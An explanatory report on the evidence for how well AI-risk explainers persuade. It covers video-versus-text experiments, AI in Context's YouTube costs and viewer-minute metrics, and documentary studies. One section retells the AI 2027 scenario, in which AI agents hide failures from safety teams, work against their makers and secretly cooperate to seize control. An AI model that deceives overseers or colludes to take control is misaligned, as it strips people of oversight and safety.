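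A later experiment by Wittenberg found even less of a difference. According to Zimmerman (2023), in *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, over 2,000 Americans were surveyed twice, several days apart. Video and text changed their policy opinions about equally at first, and both effects had faded only slightly, and were still about equal, by the second survey. So video doesn't seem to make up for its small immediate advantage over text by having longer-lasting effects, at least over a few days.

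The political advertisements raised the importance people gave to a topic only slightly more as video (0.15 standard deviations) than as text (0.11). This might encourage advocates who want AI to rank higher among voters' concerns, but people answered immediately after the message, when any topic is likely to seem more important than it will a day later.

### What video makes believable

Video's greater believability should help most when an audience doubts that something happened. Footage of the people who investigated the Hugging Face incident, for example, might convince viewers who would doubt a written account. Footage of a famous scientist giving a warning might help in the same way, though probably few people doubt that Geoffrey Hinton said what newspapers quote him as saying.

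The main claim of an explainer about existential risk is that something could happen in the future, and nobody can film that. An animation of an AI system taking control only illustrates the argument. Wittenberg and colleagues used authentic clips, so their result on belief doesn't cover dramatised scenes.

Even for events that can be filmed, video's advantage over text may depend on the subject. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims about the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the disappearance of flight MH370. Video made the claims about Ukraine more credible than text did, but made no difference for MH370. Earlier experiments by Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025), reported in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?*, found that misleadingly edited videos were no more credible than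 false text or images.

Video was far more persuasive in one recent study. *Big World, Little Me* (2026) compared a first-person video about the barriers people face because of their height with static slides on the same subject, with about 50 people in each group. Intentions to support accessibility rose by 1.38 points among those who watched the video and fell by 0.21 among those who saw the slides. The difference was about 2.4 standard deviations, more than twenty times video's advantage on agreement in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues.

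Effects that large are rare in persuasion research, and this one was on stated intentions, not behaviour. But first-person video suits this subject unusually well because it shows the viewer exactly what the other person sees. Much of the case for AI risk can't be shown this way because it consists of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. The closest equivalent may be a screen recording of a current model deceiving its user.

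Video might even be less effective than text in some cases. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, mentions earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text or video games. One proposed reason is that readers have to imagine the events, while viewers can take in a video with little mental effort.

### AI-generated video

Advocates can now use AI to produce realistic footage without a camera crew. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested whether such footage would make survey experiments on international relations more effective. Researchers in that field usually give people a vignette, a short description of an imagined situation, and then ask what their government should do. The preregistered experiment compared an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a plain long text and a short vignette. It measured participants'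 emotional responses, policy preferences and attentiveness.

The video's effects on emotions and policy preferences were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to do best. All three long versions beat the short vignette on everything except attentiveness.

This doesn't contradict the small advantage that Wittenberg and colleagues found. An experiment with one message per person needs about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations between two formats, and few survey experiments are that large. But a large advantage for AI-generated video now looks unlikely, at least for this kind of material. The clearest difference was between long and short versions, which gives some support to longer formats. However,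 the long versions could also include more detail, so length may matter only because it allows more information.

The experiment's results may not carry over to explainers about AI, which have to take people through an argument. A diagram or a patient speaker might help more with that than with a foreign-policy scenario, which describes an event and poses the question of how a country should respond. The experiment also used synthetic footage, so it doesn't test whether viewers respond to a real person they recognise or trust. Viewers who notice that a film warning them about AI was made by AI might find this apt or hypocritical.

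### How far one message usually moves people

The effects of ordinary political advertisements are a useful benchmark for claims about AI explainers. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In most of the study's 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to watch one campaign advertisement, two campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement.

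On average, an advertisement changed viewers' ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.049 points on a five-point favourability scale, equivalent to one viewer in twenty moving one step. It changed the share intending to vote for that candidate by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true effect could be zero. The effects also varied little between advertisements. After allowing for chance, nearly all the advertisements probably had true effects on favourability between −0.09 and 0.19 points.

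The highest single result was much larger, at 0.43 points after a correction in the study's *Errata*. The published paper had put it at over half a point, and the correction did not change the main averages. A campaign that tested only that advertisement would have believed the advertisement was almost nine times as effective as the average one. Its true effect was probably far smaller, and the same caution applies to whichever AI video scores highest in a small test.

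AI explainers may well do better than this benchmark. By 2016 most Americans had firm opinions about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and television was saturated with advertisements, so the experiments measured the effect of seeing one more. Far fewer people have heard the case for AI risk. The issue advertisements in Wittenberg's first experiment moved viewers by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk moved readers by about a quarter of a point.

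A single short message therefore normally has an effect of 0.05 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The Observatory's best items raised concern by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, equivalent to 0.6 on a five-point scale. Full articles and interviews have more time to persuade than an advertisement does, but this rise is at least twice the normal size, which is another reason to suspect that the questions caused part of it.

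### People who are free to leave

All these experiments measured a message's effect on people who had agreed to watch or read it. Online, a message also has to get people to stop scrolling and keep watching or reading. Rand told MIT News that video might capture attention better than text, which would give it a larger audience without making it more persuasive. Ben Tappin, another of the researchers, added that on a platform like TikTok a small advantage per person could quickly add up.

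Wittenberg's doctoral thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?* (2023), found that across five years of political posts on Facebook, videos tended to attract more interest and attention than news articles. But when Wittenberg let people choose which political media to view and share in a controlled experiment, they showed no consistent preference for video.

Both results could be right. The videos on Facebook may have covered livelier subjects or come from more popular accounts, and Facebook also influences what people see by ranking posts and playing videos automatically. If so, an advocate would reach more people by posting a video on a site that favours video, but not by adding the same video to an email newsletter.

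### Reach multiplied by effect

Suppose an advocate can publish the same case as an article or a video. The article raises concern by 0.24 points per reader on a scale from 0 to 10, and the video by 0.20 points per viewer. (This is generous to text, given Wittenberg's results, but a well-written article might manage it.) The article would reach 10,000 people and the video 50,000. If everyone finishes, the totals are:

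- Article: 10,000 × 0.24 = 2,400 points of concern
- Video: 50,000 × 0.20 = 10,000 points of concern

The video persuades each person less than the article does, but its total effect is about four times as large. Its audience is 5 times the article's, while the article's effect per person is only 1.2 times the video's. The video is the better choice whenever the first of these ratios is larger than the second. To match the video's total, the article would need to move each reader by a full point, which is far more than the benchmark makes plausible. But if the video reached only 11,000 people, it would add 2,200 points and the article would be slightly better.

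Reach is easy to overstate, because a platform may count someone as a viewer after a few seconds. Suppose that 60% of the article's readers finish it, and that people who leave early are unaffected:

| Share of viewers who finish the video | Article total | Video total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,440 | 3,000 |
| 14.4% | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| 10% | 1,440 | 1,000 |

So the advocate needs to know how many people watched to the end, which YouTube's public view counts don't show. The table slightly understates the reach of both formats, since someone who stops halfway may still have taken in the main point.

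Reach mattered more than persuasiveness in a large study of posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Jennifer Allen and colleagues measured how 130 headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated, according to CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases. They used the results to predict the effects of 13,206 links on Facebook. MIT Sloan explains that they then combined these predictions with the number of users who had viewed each link.

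Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged stories that made vaccines seem dangerous did 46 times as much total damage as the flagged links. One Chicago Tribune article, about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated, reached over 50 million people. The damage totals are predictions based on the assumption that a headline affects someone scrolling through Facebook as much as it affects a survey participant asked to read it.

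Reach determined the result because it varied much more than persuasiveness did. The same is probably true of explainers about AI. The evidence suggests video is at most about twice as persuasive as text, whereas one video can easily get a thousand times as many views as another. An advocate may therefore gain more from finding a popular channel or newspaper to carry the piece than from choosing between video and text.

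Cost can reverse the choice again. If the article costs $500 and the video $10,000, in the 30% case the article adds about 2.9 points of concern per dollar and the video 0.3. The advocate could commission twenty articles for the price of the video, but this helps only if the articles reach new readers. Someone who has already paid for a video can also publish its script as an article for almost nothing. Wittenberg's transcripts were dull but still had about half the effect of the videos.

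## Explainer videos on YouTube

Explainers about AI risk have reached millions of people on YouTube, and two groups have published detailed figures on the cost. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems, reported spending and viewing figures for its channel, AI in Context. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects, used similar figures to rank channels by attention per dollar. Neither group measured whether viewers changed their minds.

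### A story about the near future

The channel's first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), came out on 9 July 2025. Its presenter, the former actor Aric Floyd, retells *AI 2027*, a scenario written by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over concerns about its conduct.

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each speeding up the development of the next. Agent-3 learns to hide its failures from the company's safety team. Researchers find evidence that its successor, Agent-4, is working against them, but an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using it. The video shows two endings. In one, American and Chinese AI systems secretly cooperate, gain control and wipe out humanity, out of indifference rather than malice. In the other, the committee votes to slow down and researchers build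 safer systems, but fewer than a dozen people end up controlling most of the world's resources.

Floyd then breaks from the story to say he doubts that events will follow this exact course, but he argues that loss of control, a race between countries and an extreme concentration of power are all plausible.

Video Highlight's summary of *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which reproduces the video's description, lists the chapter times. The story takes up more than 22 of the 34 minutes. Four sidebars explaining ideas such as feedback loops last less than five minutes in total, and the one on how an AI system comes to have the wrong goals lasts about two and a half. Viewers therefore watch an AI turn against its makers but hear little about why a real one would.

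*80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025), the launch announcement for 80,000 Hours' new channel, explains that the organization chose to tell a story because a new channel's audience doesn't yet trust it, and a video about why AI might be an existential risk might depend more on trust. A reader replied that specific predictions need more trust than an abstract argument with its assumptions stated. Both could be right, since people can enjoy a story without trusting the person telling it but need some trust to treat it as a forecast.

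The description asks viewers to do about ten things. They can message their American or British representatives with a tool from the campaign group ControlAI, take a two-hour course, apply to a research training programme, look for a job, prepare their families for advanced AI, or subscribe and leave a comment. 80,000 Hours later added a request to sign an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

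The job listings drew the most criticism. One reader of the announcement followed the careers link and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are among the companies the video warns about. 80,000 Hours replied that it lists only jobs it thinks can contribute to safety, not jobs that advance the capabilities of these companies' AI. Another reader was left with "some dread" and the feeling that there was nothing to do, and asked for more practical steps in later videos.

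### Audience and cost

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) gives figures up to December 2025. Chana Messinger heads the video team, which had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

| | AI 2027 video | Second video, on Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2025 | October 2025 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
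| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Direct spending | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The first video cost less than two cents per view. The exact figure depends on how the roughly 450 hours of staff time are valued. Messinger's total implies about $110,000 for that time, but Floyd gave Abramovitch a figure of about $75,000, which would reduce the cost per hour watched to $0.09.

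Watching 29% of a 34-minute video takes about 10 minutes. The explanation of how an AI gets the wrong goals starts after 15 minutes, and the chapter called "What Do We Do?" starts after 31. Even if everyone who missed that last chapter had left in the first second, an average of 10 minutes would allow only

10 ÷ 31 ≈ 32%

of views to have reached it, unless people skipped ahead. The true share must be well below this, because many viewers watched some of the video and then left. Most of the 8.9 million views therefore ended before Floyd asked anyone to do anything.

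Messinger attributes the video's success to its cinematic look, strong opening, emotional ending and likeable presenter, among other things, but much of it may be due to the subject. A BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* was unusually popular for that channel, and a video on it by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did about eight times as well as her average. 80,000 Hours also advertised its video in a newsletter to 500,000 people. But the share of people who clicked on the video rose over time, so the strangers YouTube recommended it to seem to have been more interested than the newsletter's readers.

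Of the viewers who pressed like or dislike on the video, 97.3% pressed like. This is weak evidence that it persuaded people, because viewers who already agree are more likely to press like. Critics in the comments called the video speculative, alarmist or too credulous about what chatbots could become.

### The second and third videos

The second video, *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, covers a real event. As *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* (2025) describes, Musk's chatbot Grok suddenly changed from a fairly neutral commentator into a sexually harassing troll that called itself "MechaHitler". The video got less than a third of the first one's views and cost more than three times as much per hour watched. Messinger suggests it was less novel and had a weaker climax. People also shared it less, with 1.1% of its traffic coming from outside YouTube, compared with 4%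 for the first.

The second video may not have held people's attention any better than the first, even though viewers watched a higher share of it. Dividing hours watched by views gives a little over 9 minutes per view for each video. A commenter, Mihkel Viires, used the 35% figure to estimate 13.5 minutes per view for the second, which is hard to reconcile with the total hours Messinger reports.

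Hank Green, one of the best-known educators on YouTube, told his followers to watch the second video twice so that the site would recommend it to everyone. Messinger couldn't see any clear effect of the endorsement on the video's views, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of Green.

The third video came out in March 2026 and addresses the complaint that the first one lacked an argument. Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, write that they had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to go through at least one whole argument for existential risk from loss of control. They based the video on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The video adapts the book's fictional scenario, explains its argument and includes the makers' disagreements with it. It also features Soares, former White House adviser Dean Ball, podcaster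 Dwarkesh Patel and a sitting member of Congress, who hold a range of views.

Messinger and Floyd also tried to make the next steps clearer by adding a web page that directs viewers based on whether they want more background, skills or opportunities. By then, the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million.

The early comments suggest that a whole argument is harder to follow. Jacob Peacock thought the video might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on one. Simon Newstead found it unclear why the story's AI released a virus and what it would gain. Both praised the production. Two comments on a forum where most readers already know the subject are weak evidence, but if these readers had trouble following the video, newcomers probably did too.

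### What the channel cannot yet measure

Messinger writes that the team has no good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what people do, and that it isn't sure what it wants viewers to do. A commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews evidence on animal advocacy, asked what the team was evaluating for. Messinger replied that the team had no final measure of success yet, called this its biggest open question, and hoped for clarity within a quarter or two.

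80,000 Hours' later published updates don't include such an evaluation. The *Half-year update* (2026), from March, reports the second video's views and the team's growth to four people, but not whether the video affected viewers. It also describes a survey of 91 employers that attributed around 181 new placements to the organisation's job board. 80,000 Hours can clearly follow up on results, but hires are much easier to trace than changes in viewers' concern. Messinger's forum comments up to October 2026 don't report a result either.

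In the meantime, the team has to guess how much an hour of viewing is worth. Messinger thinks it could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach and probably engage less deeply, but they are also less likely to have found the material otherwise. At $0.11 per hour of viewing, the equivalent of an hour of reading costs between $0.33 and $33. Messinger notes that even $33 compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile.

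The channel does run experiments on its thumbnails, the small images people see before they click. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* (2026) explains that the team makes dozens for each video and uses YouTube's testing tool to compare them for about six hours at a time. Graphs and large text do well. The team is poor at predicting which thumbnails will win, and makes most of the winners after launch. Experienced producers who can't predict what makes people click probably can't predict what will persuade them either.

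The team could test whether the video persuades people for $16,000 before fees, a tenth of what the first video cost to make. That would pay 2,000 people $12 an hour to spend 40 minutes watching either this video or an unrelated one and answering a short questionnaire. Few real viewers watch to the end, but the team would at least learn whether the full video is persuasive.

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

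Funders want to compare channels as well as videos. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a common unit, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

They divide the result by the cost. Abramovitch wrote a program to collect each video's views and length, and asked creators for their viewing data and spending. Where creators hadn't supplied viewing data, he assumed people watched 33% of each video. He included the value of unpaid work in the costs and subtracted any advertising income.

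The last three terms are judgements:

- Audience quality is 1 for a randomly chosen human being and higher for people with more influence or resources. An audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
- Fidelity is how valuable a minute of the video is compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years.
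- Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches the one the funder most wants to spread.

Suppose a 20-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and people watch 30% of it on average. That makes 600,000 viewer-minutes, or 60 per dollar. Multiplying by an audience quality of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.75 raises the score to 90. A funder who set the audience quality at 2 would get 45.

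Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would produce about 10 minutes per dollar, and advertising on YouTube or during the Super Bowl about 8. This comparison makes the channels look better than they are, because it applies quality weights to their minutes but not to those of most of the alternatives. Applying a weight of 3 for the Super Bowl's mostly American audience would raise its figure to 24 minutes per dollar.

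They concluded that the most cost-effective options were channels that earn money from their content, such as AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, and well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse. However, Cognitive Revolution is itself a podcast, and it scored well partly because Abramovitch subtracted its $500,000 of income from its $750,000 of costs. Without that subtraction, its score would fall by two thirds.

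When the pair posted the work on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a reader, Michael Dickens, recalculated the results without the quality weights. The last column below is derived from the scores he published.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views per dollar | Rank by viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 1 | 9 or 10 |
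| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 3 (tied) | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 3 (tied) | 4 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 (tied) | 7 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 7 (tied) | 6 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 9 or 10 |

Most channels rank about the same by views as by minutes. The biggest exception is Trazzi's clips, which rank first by views and near the bottom by minutes.

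Errors in the data mattered more than the choice of measure. Trazzi showed that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, when the podcast had about 1 million. Trazzi's own clips had about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, not 18. Robert Miles wrote that he had received about $300,000 in funding, not $1 million, and that the count had left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that the ranking had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include unpaid work. Even so, Miles's figures would give him more than 400 viewer-minutes per dollar and move him from seventh place to near the top.

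The quality weights are just as uncertain. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations, after asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. But Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a regular social event, and the other four worked in AI safety. As Trazzi pointed out, Miles was the first person to make such videos, so people in the field would naturally think of him first. The survey shows whom insiders remember, but it provides little evidence about the average viewer and misses people who watched Miles and did nothing as a result.

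Other people's weights can change the results more than tenfold. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality of 0.2 and his TikTok clips 0.1. Trazzi estimated 2.7 and 1.0, after lowering his first estimate for the clips in response to criticism. He has an obvious interest in a high score, but his objection to the 0.2 was reasonable. One of his most watched videos is an interview with Miles, yet in the ranking a minute of his channel counted for a sixtieth as much as a minute of Miles's. Chen expected disagreement about quality and wanted people to enter their own weights in the spreadsheet, but a funder who does so gets a ranking that largely reflects the funder's own opinions.

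In the same discussion, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory calculated that its newspaper articles had produced 254 minutes of reading per dollar, before any adjustment for quality, which would put them in the same range as good videos. But the estimate is based mostly on circulation, and many people who buy a newspaper don't read every article in it. If one buyer in five read these articles, the figure would be about 51 minutes per dollar.

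The method also measures average past results, but a funder needs to know what additional money will achieve. Hits raise the average, and funding another video doesn't guarantee another hit. AI in Context had released only one long video when Abramovitch and Chen ranked it. Its next one did less well, as Messinger had said in the discussion it probably would.

### Writing Doom

A commenter on the forum applied the method to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film about superintelligence that Suzy Shepherd wrote and directed in 2024. It had 507,000 views and had won a $20,000 grand prize in a Future of Life Institute contest. If viewers watched a third of it on average, the sum is

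507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

This is before any adjustment for quality. The assumption about viewing time is reasonable, since people watched 29% and 35% of the AI in Context videos.

The cost is much less certain, because the prize reflects what the institute offered, not what Shepherd spent. The commenter didn't know whether the prize covered her expenses and her time. Trazzi believes she made the film for less than $20,000, and perhaps less than $10,000, not counting her own work. If she spent $10,000 and her time was worth $50,000, the film produced 76 viewer-minutes per dollar, a third of the original estimate.

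For a funder who wants more films like it, the prize understates the cost, because it leaves out what was spent on the other entries. The institute could pick a winner only because other people made films too. If a contest attracts 20 films that each cost $10,000, and only the winner finds an audience, the total cost is $200,000 and the winner's viewing time comes to 23 minutes per dollar.

*Writing Doom* may still be worth more than its viewer-minutes indicate. Trazzi (2025) argues in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that original work should score higher, because people who follow the subject tend to subscribe to all the channels. The viewer-minute method counts a fifth video about *AI 2027* in full, even though someone who has watched four will probably learn little from it but may learn something from a new story.

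### Attention, belief and action

Several readers objected that the method measures only how much people watch. One compared a viewer-minute to a mosquito net handed out by a charity, rather than a case of malaria prevented. Charities can reasonably count nets because trials have shown how much malaria the nets prevent. Nobody has run an equivalent trial for these videos, so a funder can't convert minutes into changed beliefs.

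Abramovitch replied that minutes are an imperfect proxy for engagement, and that later work should go further. This is a fair defence of a first attempt. At these prices, even a small effect would be worth the money. The effect still needs to be measured, but if one view in four of the AI 2027 video raised concern by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, about as much as the issue advertisements in Wittenberg's experiment did, 80,000 Hours would have paid about 36 cents per point.

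Trazzi objects that funders who want action should count actions. In May 2025, the channel Siliconversations released a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. According to Trazzi, it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views. Trazzi understands from the people involved that this video produced far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video, although at the same rate it would have produced 35,000.

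The likely reason is that Siliconversations devoted the whole video to the request, while the other video explained AI risk in general. The audiences also differed. People who follow a small channel may be more willing to do what its presenter asks than people to whom YouTube recommends a polished animation. Still, the difference is so large that viewer-minutes are a bad guide to how many emails a video prompts.

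Trazzi proposes replacing viewer-minutes with

views × quality weights × successful requests per view

Views multiplied by successful requests per view equals the number of successful requests, so the formula counts actions and weights them. This is easy to understand, but a video without a request scores zero. Trazzi admits that this might be short-sighted, because a video can be the first step towards a career change that takes years. The formula also rewards easy requests, since a creator could raise the score by asking for a signature instead of a phone call, even if legislators take calls more seriously.

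80,000 Hours and ControlAI could settle part of this by publishing how many people followed the links under each video, as Trazzi suggests. If the AI 2027 video had matched the Siliconversations rate, it would have produced over 220,000 emails. It almost certainly produced fewer, since most views ended long before the request, but a tenth of that number would still be 11 times the Siliconversations total.

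### Very short clips

Multiplying views by length assumes that each minute is worth the same. Dickens doubted this because the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to the 100 million. At those numbers, people would watch 300 to 360 million minutes of the long video and 200 million of the short one, so even he seems to value a minute of the short video more, all else equal.

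His main argument against short clips is that they don't make people act. He asked Dickens, "when have you ever taken action due to a 0.1-1 min video?" Another commenter replied that almost nobody acts on a 30-minute video either, and that a clip is valuable because of what the viewer sees next. Someone who watches a 45-second clip about AI risk will get more such videos in their feed, and may never have heard of the subject before. People who choose a long podcast about AI are more likely to be convinced already.

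Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, decided against short clips because the people who make them have little influence over their audiences. His evidence is what advertisers and sponsors pay, which he puts at 10 to 100 times less per view for short clips than for long videos. But a 30-second clip is 20 to 80 times shorter than a video of 10 to 40 minutes, so the price per minute may be about the same. Spartz's own long videos also point to diminishing returns. He earned about $7 per 1,000 views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so making a video four times as long didn't even double the income. (YouTube decides how many advertisements to show, so this isn't a clean measure of influence.)

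Follows and subscriptions give some idea of what viewers do next. Trazzi's most viewed TikTok clip had 1.4 million views. About 15% of viewers watched to the end, and 11,000 people followed his account, or 0.8% of views. The AI 2027 video gained subscribers at 2.2% of views and the Grok video at 1.9%. The long videos therefore gained two to three times as many followers per view, but they took far longer to watch and cost far more to make.

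Six of Trazzi's ten most viewed short clips last more than a minute, and four last more than two, so his results provide little evidence about 30-second clips.

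## Documentaries and films whose effects were measured

Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Blackfish*, among other films, as precedents for mobilising the public about AI. Researchers have studied these films much more closely than the YouTube videos on AI, surveying audiences and tracking what people bought, protested against or stopped visiting. The results are more mixed than the films' reputations suggest.

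### Why a film is hard to measure

People choose which films to see, so a survey that finds viewers more worried than non-viewers may show only that people who were already worried were more likely to watch. *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) quotes a Time article's joke that the converted saw *An Inconvenient Truth* while everyone else went to *Pirates of the Caribbean*.

Surveying the same viewers before and after the film removes this problem, but it can't separate the film's effect from that of other news on the subject. People who never see a major film also hear about it from reviews, interviews and friends. If this makes them more worried too, comparing viewers with non-viewers will understate the film's total influence.

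Laboratory experiments avoid both problems but have others. Howell, who studied the climate film *The Age of Stupid*, repeats the criticism that laboratory tests of frightening messages rely too much on students, use unrealistic viewing conditions and measure the effects too soon. The timing probably matters a lot. Albertson and Lawrence (2009), in *After the Credits Roll*, cite a 1999 meta-analysis in which experiments found significantly larger media effects than surveys did, and they suspect this is partly because experimenters ask their questions straight after the programme.

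### *An Inconvenient Truth*

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is mostly a lecture on climate change by former US vice-president Al Gore. It played in more than 1,000 American cinemas and won the Academy Award for best documentary.

Nolan tested the film on a sample of cinema-goers and a sample of students. The title of her 2010 paper gives the main findings: *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*. But a review of research on the film, published in The Conversation ten years after its release, notes that a follow-up survey a month later found this willingness had not necessarily led to action. The review also describes a British experiment in which selected clips made people feel more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived.

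National opinion changed at about the same time. According to Jacobsen, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% in June 2006 to 50% in July. The film can't have produced much of this directly. It earned about $20 million in those two months, which at roughly $6.50 a ticket means about 3 million viewers, or 1.4% of American adults. Even if every viewer had started out unconvinced and left convinced, the national figure would have risen by only 1.4 points. The other 7 or 8 points must have come from publicity about the film, other news or sampling error.

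Jacobsen instead looked for an effect on behaviour, using sales of carbon offsets. An offset is a payment, averaging about $100 in these data, towards projects that reduce carbon emissions. Carbonfund, a non-profit that sells offsets, supplied the date and zip code of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008. The film's distributor supplied the 1,389 zip codes where cinemas had shown it. Jacobsen then compared purchases within 10 miles of any of those zip codes with purchases further away, before, during and after the film's run.

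This works like the comparison between the AI video and the bread-making video, except that distance takes the place of random assignment and the changes are percentages. Suppose, with invented figures, that people near cinemas bought 200 offsets in the two months before the film and 330 in the two months after it opened, while people further away bought 40 and then 44. Purchases grew by 65% near cinemas, but they would presumably have grown by 10% without the film, as they did elsewhere. The effect is therefore

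(330 ÷ 200) ÷ (44 ÷ 40) = 1.65 ÷ 1.10 = 1.5

or an increase of 50%. In Jacobsen's data, the increase for June and July 2006 was also about 50%, with estimates from 45% to 63% depending on the statistical model.

The method counts everyone in an area, so it doesn't compare people who chose to see the film with people who didn't. It also removes the effect of national news, if that news changed offset purchases by the same percentage in both kinds of area. This main assumption could be wrong, because cinemas showing the film tended to be in more liberal areas, where people might have bought more offsets in response to the same climate news. When Jacobsen allowed for differences between the areas' populations and for gradual changes over time, the estimate fell only slightly, to about 40%.

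Other checks support the result. The increase was largest within five miles of a cinema and shrank with distance up to about 15 miles, roughly an hour's round trip by car. Purchases in the two kinds of area followed similar paths before the film opened and after it left cinemas. They also did so in June and July 2007, so the difference doesn't seem to recur every summer.

The comparison rests on few purchases. In other months, people near cinemas bought about 7.4 times as many offsets as people further away. During the film's first two months, people near cinemas bought 544. If the ratio was 50% higher in those months, people further away must have bought only about 49. Chance can easily change such a small number by a quarter. By a rough calculation, the true increase could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

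The increase was also tiny in absolute terms. Jacobsen attributes 182 extra Carbonfund purchases to the film. If every other seller of offsets had the same increase, the national total would be about 7,280, or one extra offset for about every 420 tickets sold. That would cover one year's emissions from running 5,500 households. The Siliconversations video about emailing representatives led to at least one email for every 40 views, about ten times the film's rate, although an email costs nothing and an offset cost about $100. Gore's film also made its specific suggestions, such as changing a light bulb or driving less, only during the credits.

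The effect was weaker in the film's third and fourth months and had nearly disappeared by October. The offsets typically covered one year, so a lasting change should have produced a second rise when they expired in the summer of 2007, but none occurred. Carbonfund didn't specifically remind buyers that their year was up, so some may have forgotten.

### *The Day After*

*The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States, had a far larger audience. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, reports that about 100 million people watched when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze (a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons) had obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Conservatives called the film propaganda, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch it alone.

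Two studies of the film seem to contradict each other. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) surveyed 510 Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before the film began, and 418 after it. It found no change in support for a mutual freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, or opinions about how likely or severe a nuclear war would be.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. They found that nuclear war had become more salient and people felt more strongly about it. People also became more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

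The two studies measured partly different things. Adams's survey mostly measured which side people took. Overpeck reports that as many as eight in ten people supported a freeze in 1982 polls, so few were left to persuade. Schofield and Pavelchak also measured salience, which can rise even when no one's opinion changes.

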